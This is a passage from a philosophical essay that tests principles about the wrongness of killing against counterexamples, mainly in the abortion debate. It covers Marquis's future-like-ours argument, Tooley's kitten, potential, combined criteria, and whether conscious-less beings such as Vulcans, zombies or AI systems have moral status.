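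This difference in loss is central to Peter Singer's view. His principle of equal consideration gives a mouse's interests the same standing as ours, but an adult human has hopes and plans that death would frustrate, and a mouse has few or none. James Rachels reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing biological life from biographical life, since a mouse has much less of a biography to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on such a view, we can have a far stronger reason to save a person than a rabbit even if the two have the same moral status.

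This explains the verdict about the mouse without favouring our own species. However, if the size of the loss settles how wrong a killing is, killing a woman of twenty is much worse than killing a man of ninety. Guillermo had only a few hours of agony ahead of him, so he lost nothing worth having, and killing him would be no worse than killing the mouse. Singer can reply that Guillermo wanted to go on living. That is a good answer in his case, but it makes the wrongness of killing depend on a wish about the future, which a newborn does not have.

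McMahan agrees that death is usually less bad for animals, but he also thinks they have a lower status. In his view, we owe persons a kind of respect that makes killing any of them equally wrong, however much or little the victim had to lose. This gives the expected answers about Guillermo, the man of ninety and the mouse. But McMahan needs a feature other than consciousness to separate persons from mice, and newborns lack the obvious candidates, such as reasoning and self-awareness. Chalmers tentatively suggests that any kind of consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious *thought* gives it full status. He admits that evidence of conscious thought in animals would challenge this.

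Singer, Rachels and McMahan disagree about the mouse's status, but they all accept that killing it is much less bad than killing a person. The argument against late abortion therefore needs a better second premise. A fetus's ability to feel is a strong reason not to hurt it and perhaps some reason not to kill it, but the same is true of the mouse.

Consciousness may not even be enough for a lower status. The philosopher Declan Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and never experiences anything else. It doesn't like or dislike the brightness, and nobody could make its life go better or worse. Smithies concludes that the blob has no moral status. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to grant it a little moral status, but says he could easily be wrong.

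### Vulcans

The capacity for consciousness could still be necessary for protection. A counterexample would have to be a being that can't have experiences but would be seriously wrong to kill. The best-known imaginary beings in this debate don't fit that description, though people sometimes discuss them as if they did.

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers asks us to imagine "Vulcans", a more extreme version of the *Star Trek* characters, who see, hear and think but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. A Vulcan might want to advance science, help her neighbours or raise a family, although she would feel no joy if she succeeded. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill her to save an hour on the way to work, and that killing a Vulcan is about as bad as killing a human.

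Vulcans are conscious but lack sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They are therefore a counterexample to sentientism, the view of Jeremy Bentham and Singer that only sentient beings have moral status. They don't refute the claim that consciousness is necessary for moral status.

Chalmers supports his verdict with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. Suppose a woman's greatest joy is a flicker of pleasure and her worst suffering is like a mild itch. If she matters as much as anyone else, it is odd that losing these faint feelings would make her not matter at all. If she matters only a little, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than excitable people, which Chalmers again calls monstrous. A sentientist can accept that she matters as much as anyone and deny that the sudden change is odd because, as with Rawls's circle, a small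 step across the boundary can decide whether someone matters at all.

The sentientist's main reason for excluding Vulcans is that they seem to have no interests. McClelland (2026) explains in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that, on this view, nothing we do seems able to help or harm a being whose experiences are all neutral. Chalmers answers that the Vulcan scientist has goals and that killing her would put an end to them. Some philosophers deny that she could really have goals, because they think wanting something involves being pleased at the prospect of getting it. In reply, Chalmers cites neuroscientists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and argue that different brain systems produce the two.

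Smithies also doubts that goals without feelings give anyone a reason to act. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who has a brute urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything. The urge seems to give him no good reason to turn them on. But the Vulcan scientist isn't much like this man, because she thinks her research is important and can explain why.

Chalmers goes further and imagines a Vulcan who doesn't care whether she lives or dies. He thinks killing her would be monstrous too. A wish to live can't explain that judgment, and readers who were sure about the scientist may well hesitate.

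The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests that Vulcans could matter even if nothing in their lives is good or bad for them. If we could give a Vulcan the capacity for joy, we would have a strong reason to do so, and missing out on joy may be bad for her. This plausibly explains why we should help her, but it doesn't obviously explain why it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan whom nobody could help.

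### Zombies

A real test of whether consciousness is necessary requires a being that can think and pursue goals but has no experiences. Suppose Warren's space traveller discovers that the thinking strangers he has met have no inner life. Philosophers call such beings "zombies", but unlike the monsters in films, they look and behave like people. Some readers will still be sure that he may not eat them, but many others will now be unsure.

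Chalmers has informally polled audiences on a version of this question. A runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless you switch it to another track, where it will kill five zombies. Most people say you should switch. If the value of lives adds up, they must think that a zombie counts for less than a fifth of a human. People are much more divided when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies.

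Chalmers wavers about whether to kill the chicken to save the zombies. In practice he would kill it, because he isn't certain enough that zombies don't matter. He argues that if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, it would be reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of one chicken.

These answers don't settle how bad it is to kill a zombie. We often have more reason to save one person than another, for example because she has longer to live, even though killing either would be seriously wrong. Several philosophers have therefore argued that beings without experiences could matter. Their usual test case is artificial intelligence (AI), since a computer program might reason and pursue goals whether or not it has experiences.

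### Welfare without experience

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that consciousness isn't necessary for welfare, meaning a life that can go better or worse for the one who lives it. Their argument is roughly:

1. Some things that make a life go better, such as satisfied desires or knowledge, don't require consciousness.
2. A being has welfare if and only if it is capable of having at least one of these goods.
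3. So a being can have welfare without being conscious.

To get from welfare to moral status, we also need a second premise, called "Simple Connection", that anything with welfare matters for its own sake.

The argument draws on the common belief that our lives can go better or worse without feeling any different. Suppose two men are equally happy because each believes his wife loves him, but only one is right. Many people think the man who is right is better off. If one man can be better off than another who feels the same, it is hard to see why a being that feels nothing couldn't also be better or worse off.

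Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add the example of a zombie whose desires are often satisfied. Someone who thinks consciousness is necessary must say that this does the zombie no good. If the zombie then had a single experience, an unchanging field of white, it would be conscious, but it seems absurd that the white field could turn its satisfied desires into benefits. They think a constant mild pleasure wouldn't do so either.

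Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026), grants their first premise but rejects Simple Connection. He doesn't think plants have welfare just because they can be healthy, even though health is plausibly one of the goods that make a life go better. Being loved is plausibly another such good, but an orchid is no better off because its owner loves it. He argues that these goods contribute to welfare only when they belong to a conscious subject.

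Veit agrees that the white field would make no difference, since what matters is sentience, not just any experience. He accepts that the zombie with the constant pleasure has welfare, but not that its satisfied desires add to it, because the pleasure is unrelated to the desires. He thinks that if an AI instead felt satisfaction whenever it achieved what it wanted, we would judge that success was good for it.

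Paul Taylor would have rejected the plant example, because he thought a plant has a good of its own. But if Simple Connection gives welfare to plants, having welfare can't be enough to make killing seriously wrong. Organisations are another difficult case, because states and companies seem to have goals, and *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* (Takahashi 2026) defends the idea that groups have well-being. Even if this is right, nobody thinks that closing a company, apart from its effects on staff and customers, is about as bad as killing a person. So Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could be right about welfare without having found a being that it is seriously wrong to kill.

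One of your desires can come true while you are in dreamless sleep, and this seems good for you. People who think welfare requires consciousness can allow for this by requiring only the *capacity* for consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a being could then have welfare without ever having an experience. Veit accepts this. He imagines scientists who print an exact copy of a living human, keep it frozen and unconscious, and destroy it five years later. He finds it obvious that the copy is a subject with welfare, although its level of welfare is zero.

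Readers who think it would be wrong to smother Ada will probably agree with him. But this position makes his reply about the orchid harder to defend. If goods count only when they belong to a conscious subject, and nothing has ever mattered to the frozen copy, he has to explain why the mere possibility of experience makes it a subject.

A separate dispute is whether existing AI systems have desires or knowledge at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some "language agents", programs that use a language model to plan and act, already have welfare. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) replies that the leading theories of welfare don't imply this. If correct, this reply would weaken Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim about today's systems, but not their argument about what is possible.

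### Why experience might be necessary

Veit's reply relies on the common view that nothing can be good or bad *for* a being unless there is something it is like to be that being. A storm can damage an empty house, but the damage isn't bad for the house. Similarly, a zombie that spends years trying to prove a theorem and fails won't feel disappointed.

The simplest defense of this thought is that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for anyone. But then failure isn't bad for a Vulcan either, since she can't feel disappointed. Anyone who wants to protect Vulcans but not zombies therefore needs a different explanation. In one he calls speculative, Chalmers suggests that knowledge, friendship and success can be valuable for more than how they feel, but only for a conscious being, because things *mean* something only to conscious beings.

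This fits the usual verdicts about both Vulcans and zombies, but it is less clearly an argument for them. Someone who thinks that a zombie's projects matter will deny that meaning requires experience, and can point out that the zombie would change its plans, make sacrifices and argue with its critics for the sake of the theorem. Chalmers accepts that it wouldn't be unreasonable to give such beings partial, or perhaps even full, moral status.

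### Persons without experience

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, try to avoid the question of welfare. They begin with John Rawls's account of what makes citizens free and equal, which refers to two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation and acting on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue one's own view of a worthwhile life. Their argument is:

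1. Any being with both moral powers is a person, with full and equal standing in questions of political justice.
2. Neither power requires sentience.
3. An AI system without sentience could in principle have both powers.
4. So an AI system without sentience could in principle be a person.

They don't think any current system has these powers. They use "sentience" loosely, and mean their conclusion to cover systems that have no experiences at all.

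The second premise needs the most defence. A sense of justice seems to involve a sincere commitment to fairness, and a machine that feels nothing may seem unable to be sincere. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that Rawls wanted citizens who keep to fair terms even when they would gain by cheating. A machine could have that disposition, and we could test it in many simulated situations, which we can't do with people. As for a view of the worthwhile life, they describe an artist devoted to her work and unconcerned about her own happiness. On Rawls's account, her claims on society don't depend on how strongly she feels about her art.

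They consider the objection that only sentient beings can have a good of their own. A critic may say that achieving its aims is no more good for an AI than calculating a profit is for a spreadsheet. They reply that the objection relies on a disputed theory of welfare, while Rawls wanted an account of persons that people with very different theories could share. They add that if an AI can state and revise its own aims, it would be paternalistic to tell it that achieving them can't be good for it.

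The charge of paternalism isn't convincing by itself, because we can be paternalistic only towards someone who has a good of her own, and the critic doubts that the AI has one. We also can't be sure how much to infer from Rawls's silence about sentience, since he was thinking of human citizens, who can all feel. The two powers might be enough to identify the right beings among creatures that feel, but not enough for moral status in a being that can't feel. In Marquis's terms, the first premise could be an accidental generalization.

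Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that Rawls wasn't offering a complete theory of moral status, and their argument is more persuasive as one about politics. People who can't agree whether a machine has experiences may need another way to decide how to treat it. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) defends a more directly moral claim, that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has no welfare. He also notes that on some plausible views, nothing can be autonomous without being conscious. If one of those views is correct, an autonomous zombie is impossible and can't serve as a counterexample.

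### Kammerer's attack on the importance of consciousness

In *Ethics without sentience* (2022), François Kammerer argues that consciousness is probably not special enough to determine who matters morally. He assumes materialism, the view that the mind consists only of physical processes. If materialism is true, he thinks, either consciousness is an illusion and doesn't exist, or it exists but is very different from what it seems to be when we attend to our own experiences.

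If consciousness doesn't exist, it can't be necessary for moral status, because killing ordinary adults would still be seriously wrong. Most people find it unbelievable that they have no experiences, so Kammerer also gives two arguments that assume consciousness is real but physical.

One argument is that there may often be no fact about whether an animal is conscious. Suppose human consciousness turns out to be a certain way of sharing information across the brain. An octopus's brain will share information in a way that is only partly similar. Even if we knew everything about both brains, we might still have to *decide* whether to call the octopus "conscious". But how we may treat an octopus surely can't depend on a decision about a word.

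Kammerer's other argument is about our evidence that pain is bad. We are sure that it is because its badness seems obvious when we feel it. But if materialism is true, introspection misleads us about what pain is. Kammerer infers that we shouldn't rely so much on introspection to judge the value of pain.

A sentientist could reply to the argument about the octopus that moral status may have blurred edges too, and that an unclear case doesn't cast doubt on clear ones, such as a person and a stone. The sentientist could add that someone with a toothache could be wrong about the physical nature of pain but right that it is bad, just as people knew that water quenches thirst long before they knew its chemistry. Kammerer would answer that we can check what water does, while our only evidence of pain's special badness comes from the source he distrusts. The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended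 sentientism against both arguments, and Kammerer has replied to him in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

If Kammerer is right, we lose our main reason for thinking that zombies don't matter. That doesn't yet give us a reason to think they do, because his arguments against consciousness don't show that thought or goals have the importance consciousness was supposed to have.

### Why these verdicts are less secure

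In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe an imaginary AI called Antony, who matches or exceeds human abilities at almost every mental task. They think he might well be conscious, but they argue that even if he isn't, he might matter morally because of his desires, his agency or his potential to develop his abilities. They claim that the theories behind these suggestions are together too plausible to ignore, though they don't claim that any one of them is probable.

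This is a good reason to be careful with Antony, but it doesn't make him a counterexample to the principle that only conscious beings have protection. A counterexample requires a verdict we have strong reason to accept, and "it might be wrong to destroy Antony" is compatible with the principle.

The sleeping adult is much better evidence than the zombie. Everyone has slept and knows what it is like to wake up, and people agree that killing a sleeper is murder whatever their theory of consciousness. Nobody has knowingly met a zombie. To imagine one, we have to picture someone who talks and acts as we do but has no experiences, and it is hard to be sure that we have left them all out. Veit adds that, on most leading theories, a being organised exactly like a human would have to be conscious, so the example may be impossible.

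A real machine would be a less fanciful example, but we don't know whether real machines have experiences. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with different degrees of confidence in competing theories of consciousness. For current language models, its estimates of the probability of consciousness ranged from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions they entered. They stress that these figures show how much the assumptions matter, not how likely the systems are to be conscious. Someone who feels it would be wrong to destroy such a system may therefore feel this only because they suspect it is conscious.

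Even if we were sure that killing a thinking zombie is seriously wrong, this would do little to show that killing Emm is. A defender of abortion could agree about the zombie and say instead that killing is seriously wrong only if the victim can either think or have experiences, and Emm can do neither.

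## Repaired principles: potential, a valuable future and combined criteria

Philosophers who find that single features fail often combine them with "or", as in the claim that killing is seriously wrong only if the victim can either think or have experiences. Others appeal to what the victim could become or stands to lose, rather than to what she is like now.

### Potential

Emm can't reason yet, but she will if her pregnancy continues normally:

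1. Emm is a potential person.
2. It is always seriously wrong to kill a potential person.
3. So it is seriously wrong to kill Emm.

Here "person" has its psychological sense. Korman accepts the first premise and admits that it is hard to think of an uncontroversial counterexample to the second. Grass, worms and skin cells don't work as counterexamples because they will never be persons. Embryos are the obvious potential persons that someone might think it fine to kill, but they are the subject of the argument, so using them as a counterexample would be controversial.

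Korman therefore attacks the reason people have for believing the second premise, which is that persons have a right to life. He could become president of the United States, but that doesn't allow him to pardon criminals now. The example refutes the general claim that anyone who could become an X already has the rights of an X, though the second premise might still be true for some other reason.

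One reply is that people become president by winning an election, not simply by growing up. Childhood is a closer comparison, but Jaworska and Tannenbaum note that a small child still lacks an adult's right to own property. They also describe a better reply, that potential often affects how we should treat someone now. For example, we give extra lessons to children who could become great musicians, and we would wrong children, but not dogs, if we did nothing to prepare them to vote.

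However, these children already matter, and their potential only affects what we owe them. Paul Bassen argued similarly in 1982 that a being's prospects count only once something else has made it capable of being a victim. Marquis replied that this begs the question, because the two sides disagree about what makes a being capable of being a victim. He is right, but for the same reason, the example of the music lessons doesn't show that potential is enough by itself.

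### Tooley's kitten

Tooley tried to refute the appeal to potential directly. He imagined a chemical that, injected into a newborn kitten's brain, would make it grow into a cat that could think and talk. Such a cat would have as strong a right to life as we do. His argument is roughly:

1. It isn't seriously wrong to leave a newborn kitten uninjected and kill it instead.
2. If it isn't seriously wrong to refrain from starting a process, it isn't seriously wrong to stop the process before it produces its result.
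3. So it isn't seriously wrong to kill a kitten that someone has injected by accident, as long as it can't yet think.
4. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human fetus.
5. So if it is seriously wrong to kill a human fetus, its potential isn't the reason.

Tooley calls the second premise the "moral symmetry principle". It applies only if the motive is the same in both cases, stopping the process takes little effort, and nothing else of moral importance is at stake. He supports it with the example of Jones, who wants Smith dead. In one version, Jones shoots him. In the other, Jones sees that a bomb is about to kill Smith and says nothing, glad that he doesn't have to kill Smith himself. Jones seems equally bad in both versions.

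But Smith already exists in both versions and has full moral status. The example suggests that letting someone die can be as bad as killing him, which is a different claim from saying that destroying someone is no worse than never having created him. The requirement that nothing else of moral importance is at stake is also a problem. Someone who thinks potential matters will say that the injection made an important difference, because there is now a being with far more to lose.

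The fourth premise is controversial too. DeGrazia (2007), in *Must We Have Full Moral Status Throughout Our Existence?*, distinguishes natural potential, which comes from a thing's own nature, from extrinsic potential, such as a rock's potential to be a paperweight. An ordinary kitten could become a thinker only in the extrinsic sense. A defender could say that the injected kitten's potential is unnatural as well, since cats don't normally learn to talk. But suppose a drug given in the tenth week corrects a genetic defect that would have prevented a human fetus from ever reasoning. People who think healthy fetuses have full protection would be unlikely to deny it to her because her potential came from a drug.

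They would be more consistent if they said that killing the injected kitten *is* seriously wrong. That is less absurd than Tooley suggests, especially if we picture the cat a year later, asking about its childhood, so his example isn't a clear counterexample. But the argument from potential still lacks support. As DeGrazia says, everyone agrees that a developed ability to reason is enough for full moral status, but it begs the question to infer that an undeveloped one is enough too.

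### Marquis's argument from a valuable future

Marquis tries to avoid this gap by starting with what makes it wrong to kill an adult. He concludes that killing is wrong mainly because the victim loses all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of his life. He rejects two other explanations. Killing brutalises the killer only because it is already a terrible thing to do, so the brutalising can't be what makes it wrong. The grief of friends can't be the reason either, because it is also wrong to kill a hermit.

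Marquis's *An Argument That Abortion Is Wrong* compares dying now with falling into a coma now and dying in it thirty years later. The coma doesn't seem any better, even though it adds thirty years of biological life, so the loss of biological life isn't what makes death bad.

He sets two conditions for explaining why killing is wrong. The explanation must fit our judgements about cases, and no other natural property may provide a better one. (A natural property is an ordinary factual feature, not a moral one.)

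His theory does well on the first condition. It explains why killing is among the worst of crimes, and why people who know they are dying think of their death as a misfortune. It implies that killing newborns is wrong. It also allows that a patient who faces only agony and wants to die may lose nothing if someone kills him. The theory leaves open whether any animals have futures enough like ours to make killing them seriously wrong.

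To meet the second condition, Marquis has to rule out rival explanations. One is that killing is wrong because it frustrates the victim's desire to live. Marquis cites people who are asleep or suicidal as counterexamples, and also objects that we want to live because life is good. If life were good only because we wanted it, a doctor could spare a dying woman her loss by giving her a pill that took away her wish to live.

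Another rival explanation is that killing is wrong because it *interrupts* a valuable life already under way, which would not apply to Emm. Marquis tests this by varying a patient's past. If she has good years ahead, it is wrong to kill her whether she spent the last month happily, in agony or in a coma. A happy past doesn't make killing her wrong if she has only agony ahead. He infers that only the future explains why killing is wrong. This is a good way to separate the two explanations, but every patient he considers has been conscious at some time. To remove the past completely, we would need someone like Ada, and people disagree about her.

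Korman puts the resulting argument like this:

1. It is seriously wrong to kill something if killing it deprives it of a future like ours.
2. Killing Emm deprives her of a future like ours.
3. So it is seriously wrong to kill Emm.

The comparison with the presidency doesn't affect this argument. On Marquis's theory, an adult's protection depends on the life he would have had, so Marquis doesn't infer the protection of potential persons from that of persons.

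### Contraception and other test cases

Guillermo isn't a counterexample, because the first premise states only a sufficient condition. A counterexample must have a valuable future and still be fine to kill. Tooley's injected kitten has a valuable future, but Marquis can say that killing it would be seriously wrong. He can also say that killing its uninjected littermate would not be, since the littermate has no such future to lose.

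Contraception seems to be a more serious problem, because a spermicide kills millions of sperm. Korman answers that no sperm has a future like ours, not even one that fertilizes an egg, because it dissolves after releasing its genetic material. Contraception prevents someone with a valuable future from coming into existence, but the principle is only about killing those who already exist.

Marquis asks who the victim of contraception would be. It would be arbitrary to choose only the sperm or only the egg. If both are victims, contraception destroys two futures, although at most one person would have been born. If the victim is the pair, there are hundreds of millions of possible pairs.

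The point about pairs doesn't cover every case. In some fertility treatments, an embryologist picks up a single sperm and injects it into a single egg. If she changes her mind just before injecting it, we know exactly which pair would have joined, but hardly anyone thinks she has done something like killing an adult. Marquis's better reply is that two separate cells aren't yet an individual who could lose anything. This is plausible, but it makes his argument depend on when an individual like us begins to exist.

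His theory also seems to make some murders much worse than others. A five-year-old loses far more than a man of 89, and Emm loses more than either. Marquis replies that killing may also be wrong because of the victim's admirable past, which would tend to reduce these differences. He adds that the value of an unlived future is so hard to measure that we have good reason to treat all murders as equal. Neither reply is convincing, because killing a selfish old man is no less serious than killing a kind one, and a difference that is hard to measure may still be large. Marquis could say instead that losing any valuable future is enough and that losing extra years doesn't make a killing worse. That fits our judgements better, but it weakens his explanation of why murder is among the worst crimes, which relied on the size of the loss.

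### Overriding factors

The case of M'Baku's bomb does refute the first premise as it stands, because Shuri has a valuable future and killing her still isn't seriously wrong. Korman therefore revises the argument:

1. It is seriously wrong to kill something if killing it deprives it of a future like ours and the killing involves no overriding factor.
2. Killing Emm deprives her of a future like ours.
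3. Killing Emm involves no overriding factor.
4. So it is seriously wrong to kill Emm.

Korman tests each candidate for an overriding factor by asking whether it could justify killing an ordinary adult. Parents may not kill a grown son who lives off them, so Korman concludes that the burden of pregnancy isn't an overriding factor. He concludes the same about disruption to Taylor's plans, using the example of an actress, Krystal, who comes second in an audition that would make her career. Krystal may not kill the winner to get the part.

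Korman treats a threat to life differently. Ahmed, who is drowning in quicksand, grabs Omar's leg in a panic and is pulling him under. Korman thinks Omar may push Ahmed down, since he can't save himself any other way. So the argument allows abortion to save the woman's life. Korman also allows abortion after rape, because he thinks you may unplug Thomson's violinist, whose dependence on you results from violence you couldn't control.

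Any principle about killing would need exceptions for self-defence and the prevention of catastrophe, even if nobody had ever thought about abortion, so the new clause isn't arbitrary. But much of the disagreement about Taylor now concerns the third premise. The grown son's parents lose money and sleep because of him, but he doesn't use his mother's organs. The violinist is a closer parallel, but our verdict that you may unplug him doesn't settle whether the reason is the kidnapping or the use of your body, and only the second reason would apply to Taylor.

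### Is it Emm's future?

Peter McInerney objected in 1990 that a fetus isn't related to its future in the way an adult is. An adult's memories, plans and character tie her to the person she will be in ten years. An early fetus has no mental life, so nothing of this kind ties it to the adult it may become.

McMahan has turned a similar thought into a theory. He says that the strength of your interest in a future good depends on how good it is and on how closely you are now connected, psychologically, to yourself at the time when you would enjoy it. Suppose your future contains goods with values v₁, v₂ and so on, and that the strength of the connection in each case is a number c between 0 and 1. A simple version of the theory is then:

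interest in living on = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

Marquis in effect sets every c at 1. On McMahan's view, every c for Emm is 0. *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* argues that if no psychological connections exist when we begin to exist, death at that point is no misfortune for us. A blog post, *Stacking time relative interests* (2019), calls this account neat because it explains why early abortion does no harm even though it prevents a whole life.

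The theory handles unconscious adults well. In *Utilitarianism and Interests*, McMahan explains that two mental states are psychologically connected only if they are states of the same functional brain matter. A sleeper still has the brain that stores her memories and plans, so she keeps a strong interest in waking up. Marquis's example of someone who recovers after a month of unconsciousness is therefore not a counterexample to McMahan's theory, though it refutes theories that require a victim to have mental states when killed.

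Newborns are a much harder case for the theory. A newborn's connections to her adult self are very weak, so the theory implies that death harms her only slightly. Liao argues in *Time-Relative Interests and Abortion* that if the theory permits abortion, it also permits infanticide. McMahan can't appeal to the respect he thinks we owe persons, because newborns aren't persons in his sense. The theory also implies that Ben loses little if someone kills him after the crash has erased his memories and attachments, although he has decades of good life ahead. Anyone who is sure that both killings are seriously wrong has reason to prefer Marquis's theory.

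A more radical objection is that the future isn't Emm's at all. If each of us is essentially a being with a mind, as McMahan believes, none of us was ever an early embryo. Killing Emm would then be more like contraception, since it would prevent someone from existing without depriving anyone of a future.

*Does the Identity Objection to the future-like-ours argument succeed?* describes Eric Vogelstein's reply to the objection. He argues that even if you are a mind, the embryo is the same organism that will later have that mind, so the organism has a valuable future to lose. Skott Brill answers that an organism has experiences only derivatively, because a part of it thinks.

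Brill's distinction has some force, because if the organism and the mind each had a valuable future, every murder would have two victims. But Vogelstein could reply that having something derivatively is still having it, just as a car is noisy even though only its engine makes the noise. The ordinary cases that support Marquis's theory can't settle this, because when a healthy adult is killed, the mind and the organism lose the same future at the same moment.

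### When a repair explains anything

Suppose someone proposes that killing is seriously wrong if and only if the victim is an adult human, a newborn or an intelligent Martian. This principle matches our usual judgements about grass, mice and cancer cells, but it doesn't explain them. Boonin warns that we could always invent a principle that endorses all our judgements, but that it would do nothing to support them. He prefers principles that are simple, general and able to explain. A principle looks more and more arbitrary as we add exceptions to handle counterexamples, but if we refuse to add one, we may have to give up a judgement that seemed right.

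We can check a repaired principle by asking whether there is a reason for the new part besides avoiding the counterexample. Korman's clause about overriding factors has such a reason. With a combined principle, we can also ask separately why each feature should matter.

### Requiring two features

If two features are sufficient only together, a counterexample must have both. In symbols, the principle is ∀a ((A(a) ∧ B(a)) → W(a)). Adding a feature therefore removes some counterexamples, but the principle also covers fewer beings.

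Boonin's principle applies to anyone who has both a future like ours and actual desires that can be satisfied only by living on. In Jaworska and Tannenbaum's example, a two-year-old who wants an avocado tomorrow has both. The principle also covers a sleeping adult, because she keeps her standing desires. It doesn't apply to Emm, who has no desires.

Having a valuable future and having desires each plausibly matter, but it is less clear why moral status should require both. If losing a valuable future is terrible for someone with desires, Marquis can ask why the loss should not matter at all when the victim has no desires yet. Boonin can answer that a future matters to someone only if she already has some stake in it. This explains why both features are required, though opponents of abortion won't accept it.

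An article on the campaign site Secular Pro-Life argues that Boonin's appeal to what someone would want if she were fully informed fails to explain newborns' rights. A newborn couldn't understand any information about her future, so imagining her fully informed means imagining her with a different mind. Boonin can reply that she already wants milk and warmth, which she would get by living on, but those are a small part of what she would lose by being killed.

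If his principle gives only a sufficient condition, it also can't show that killing Emm is permissible. To show this, he has to add that nothing else is sufficient, which brings back the problem of Ada and the second version of Ben.

Bonnie Steinbock requires conscious awareness for any moral status, because a being that can't care what happens to it has no interests, so nobody can do anything for its sake. She then treats potential and being someone's child as features that raise a conscious being's status. Her view therefore gives a newborn more protection than a mouse and gives an anencephalic baby none.

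Marquis replies that "interest" is ambiguous. A temporarily unconscious patient can't *take* an interest in her life support, but the life support is still *in* her interest. Steinbock could say that the patient's interests come from her earlier conscious life, and that Emm has had no such life.

Being someone's child is harder to justify as a source of moral status, since a parent's tie to her child doesn't obviously give strangers a reason not to kill the child. Suppose scientists grew a baby from artificial cells and then abandoned her. She would be nobody's child in the ordinary sense, but killing her would be as bad as killing any other baby.

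### Allowing either of two features

Joining features with "or" makes a principle about what is *necessary* harder to refute. The principle that killing is seriously wrong only when the victim has A or B has the form ∀a (W(a) → (A(a) ∨ B(a))), so a counterexample must lack both features.

The best-known proposal of this kind is that a being has full moral status if and only if it has sophisticated mental abilities or belongs to the human species. Intelligent Martians qualify through their mental abilities, newborns and people with severe impairments qualify through their species, and mice don't qualify. Jaworska and Tannenbaum say that this fits much of the commonsense view rather well. But the proposal lacks unity, because one route to full status is psychological and the other is biological.

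Having two routes to moral status isn't always a fault. A man may owe you money because he promised it or because he broke your window, and each explains the debt by itself. But the case of the impaired Martian already cast doubt on whether being human explains moral status by itself. Both routes would be connected to reasoning if the second depended on what is normal for a species, though McMahan's Superchimps are a problem for that version.

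Jaworska and Tannenbaum try to keep the connection with reasoning by looking at what the individual herself can do. A beginner who slowly presses the right piano keys is already playing the piano, though incompletely. Similarly, a baby who smiles when her father smiles is beginning to follow a rule, because he is reasonably helping her become someone who can reason. A dog may do something just as simple, but its owner has no such aim, or can't reasonably hope to achieve it.

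Jaworska and Tannenbaum extend this to many people with severe impairments, whose carers can still be guided by what it is for a human being to flourish. The proposal explains more than a bare list would, because every case involves the same ability, complete or incomplete. But they accept that an incomplete ability may give someone a higher status than a dog's without giving her *full* moral status. The proposal therefore doesn't yet explain why killing a newborn is as bad as killing an adult.

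### Warren's several principles

In her 1997 book *Moral Status: Obligations to Persons and Other Living Things*, Warren gave up the search for a single criterion and proposed seven principles. We need a good reason to harm any living thing, and a better one to kill or hurt a being that can feel. Moral agents have full and equal basic rights. Human beings who can feel but aren't moral agents have the same rights, as far as their abilities allow. Living things that are important to an ecosystem and animals that belong to our communities have a stronger status than they otherwise would. Finally, within limits, we should respect the status that other moral agents give to things.

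These principles cover nearly all the usual cases. Grass has some protection, a mouse has more, and a thinking Martian has as much protection as we do. A newborn has full rights because she is human and can feel. Emm can't feel, so her protection comes mainly from the weak principle about living things, though other people may have reason to respect the value her parents place on her.

A drawback of Warren's account is that its seven principles can conflict, so she has to rank some above others. This ranking fits common opinion, but without an independent justification it only restates the opinions it was meant to explain.

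Warren could reply that morality is this complicated, and that looking for one feature behind every obligation was a mistake. This reply is reasonable for grass and mice, because it is easy to see why life might count for a little and pain for more. It is less convincing for the principle about human beings who aren't moral agents, because it still leaves out the impaired Martian.

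## What a successful counterexample leaves unproved

If the usual verdicts about grass, oysters, newborns and sleeping adults are all correct, then neither being alive nor having a heartbeat is sufficient to make killing seriously wrong, and neither being rational nor being awake is necessary. Refuting the principle about life does not show that Taylor's abortion is permissible, and refuting the principle about consciousness does not show that it is wrong, though someone who has just refuted either principle may feel that it does.

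A counterexample can refute an argument's premise without showing that its conclusion is false. For example, someone might argue that all birds can fly, robins are birds, and so robins can fly. An ostrich refutes the first premise, but robins can still fly. Similarly, grass is alive and killing it isn't seriously wrong, so Emm's being alive isn't enough to make killing her seriously wrong, but killing her might be seriously wrong for some other reason. In the earlier notation, X(Emm) and ¬∀a (X(a) → W(a)) together imply neither W(Emm) nor ¬W(Emm).

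A refutation can still give someone a reason to change her mind. If she opposed abortion only because embryos are alive, she has no reason left to oppose it once that argument fails. But people often reject bad arguments for views they still hold. Marquis, for example, criticises the popular principles on both sides and concludes that abortion is wrong. Nobis and Grob reject several popular defences of abortion and conclude that it is usually permissible.

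### Wrongness and moral status

The tests concern how wrong a killing is, which is a separate question from the victim's moral status. Jaworska and Tannenbaum explain the difference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A being's status gives everyone reasons to treat it well for its own sake. Other reasons come from relationships or from an act's effects, and a greater loss to the victim can strengthen a reason even when status is the same. For example, it may be worse for a father to kill his own daughter than to kill a stranger's child, but the two children have the same status.

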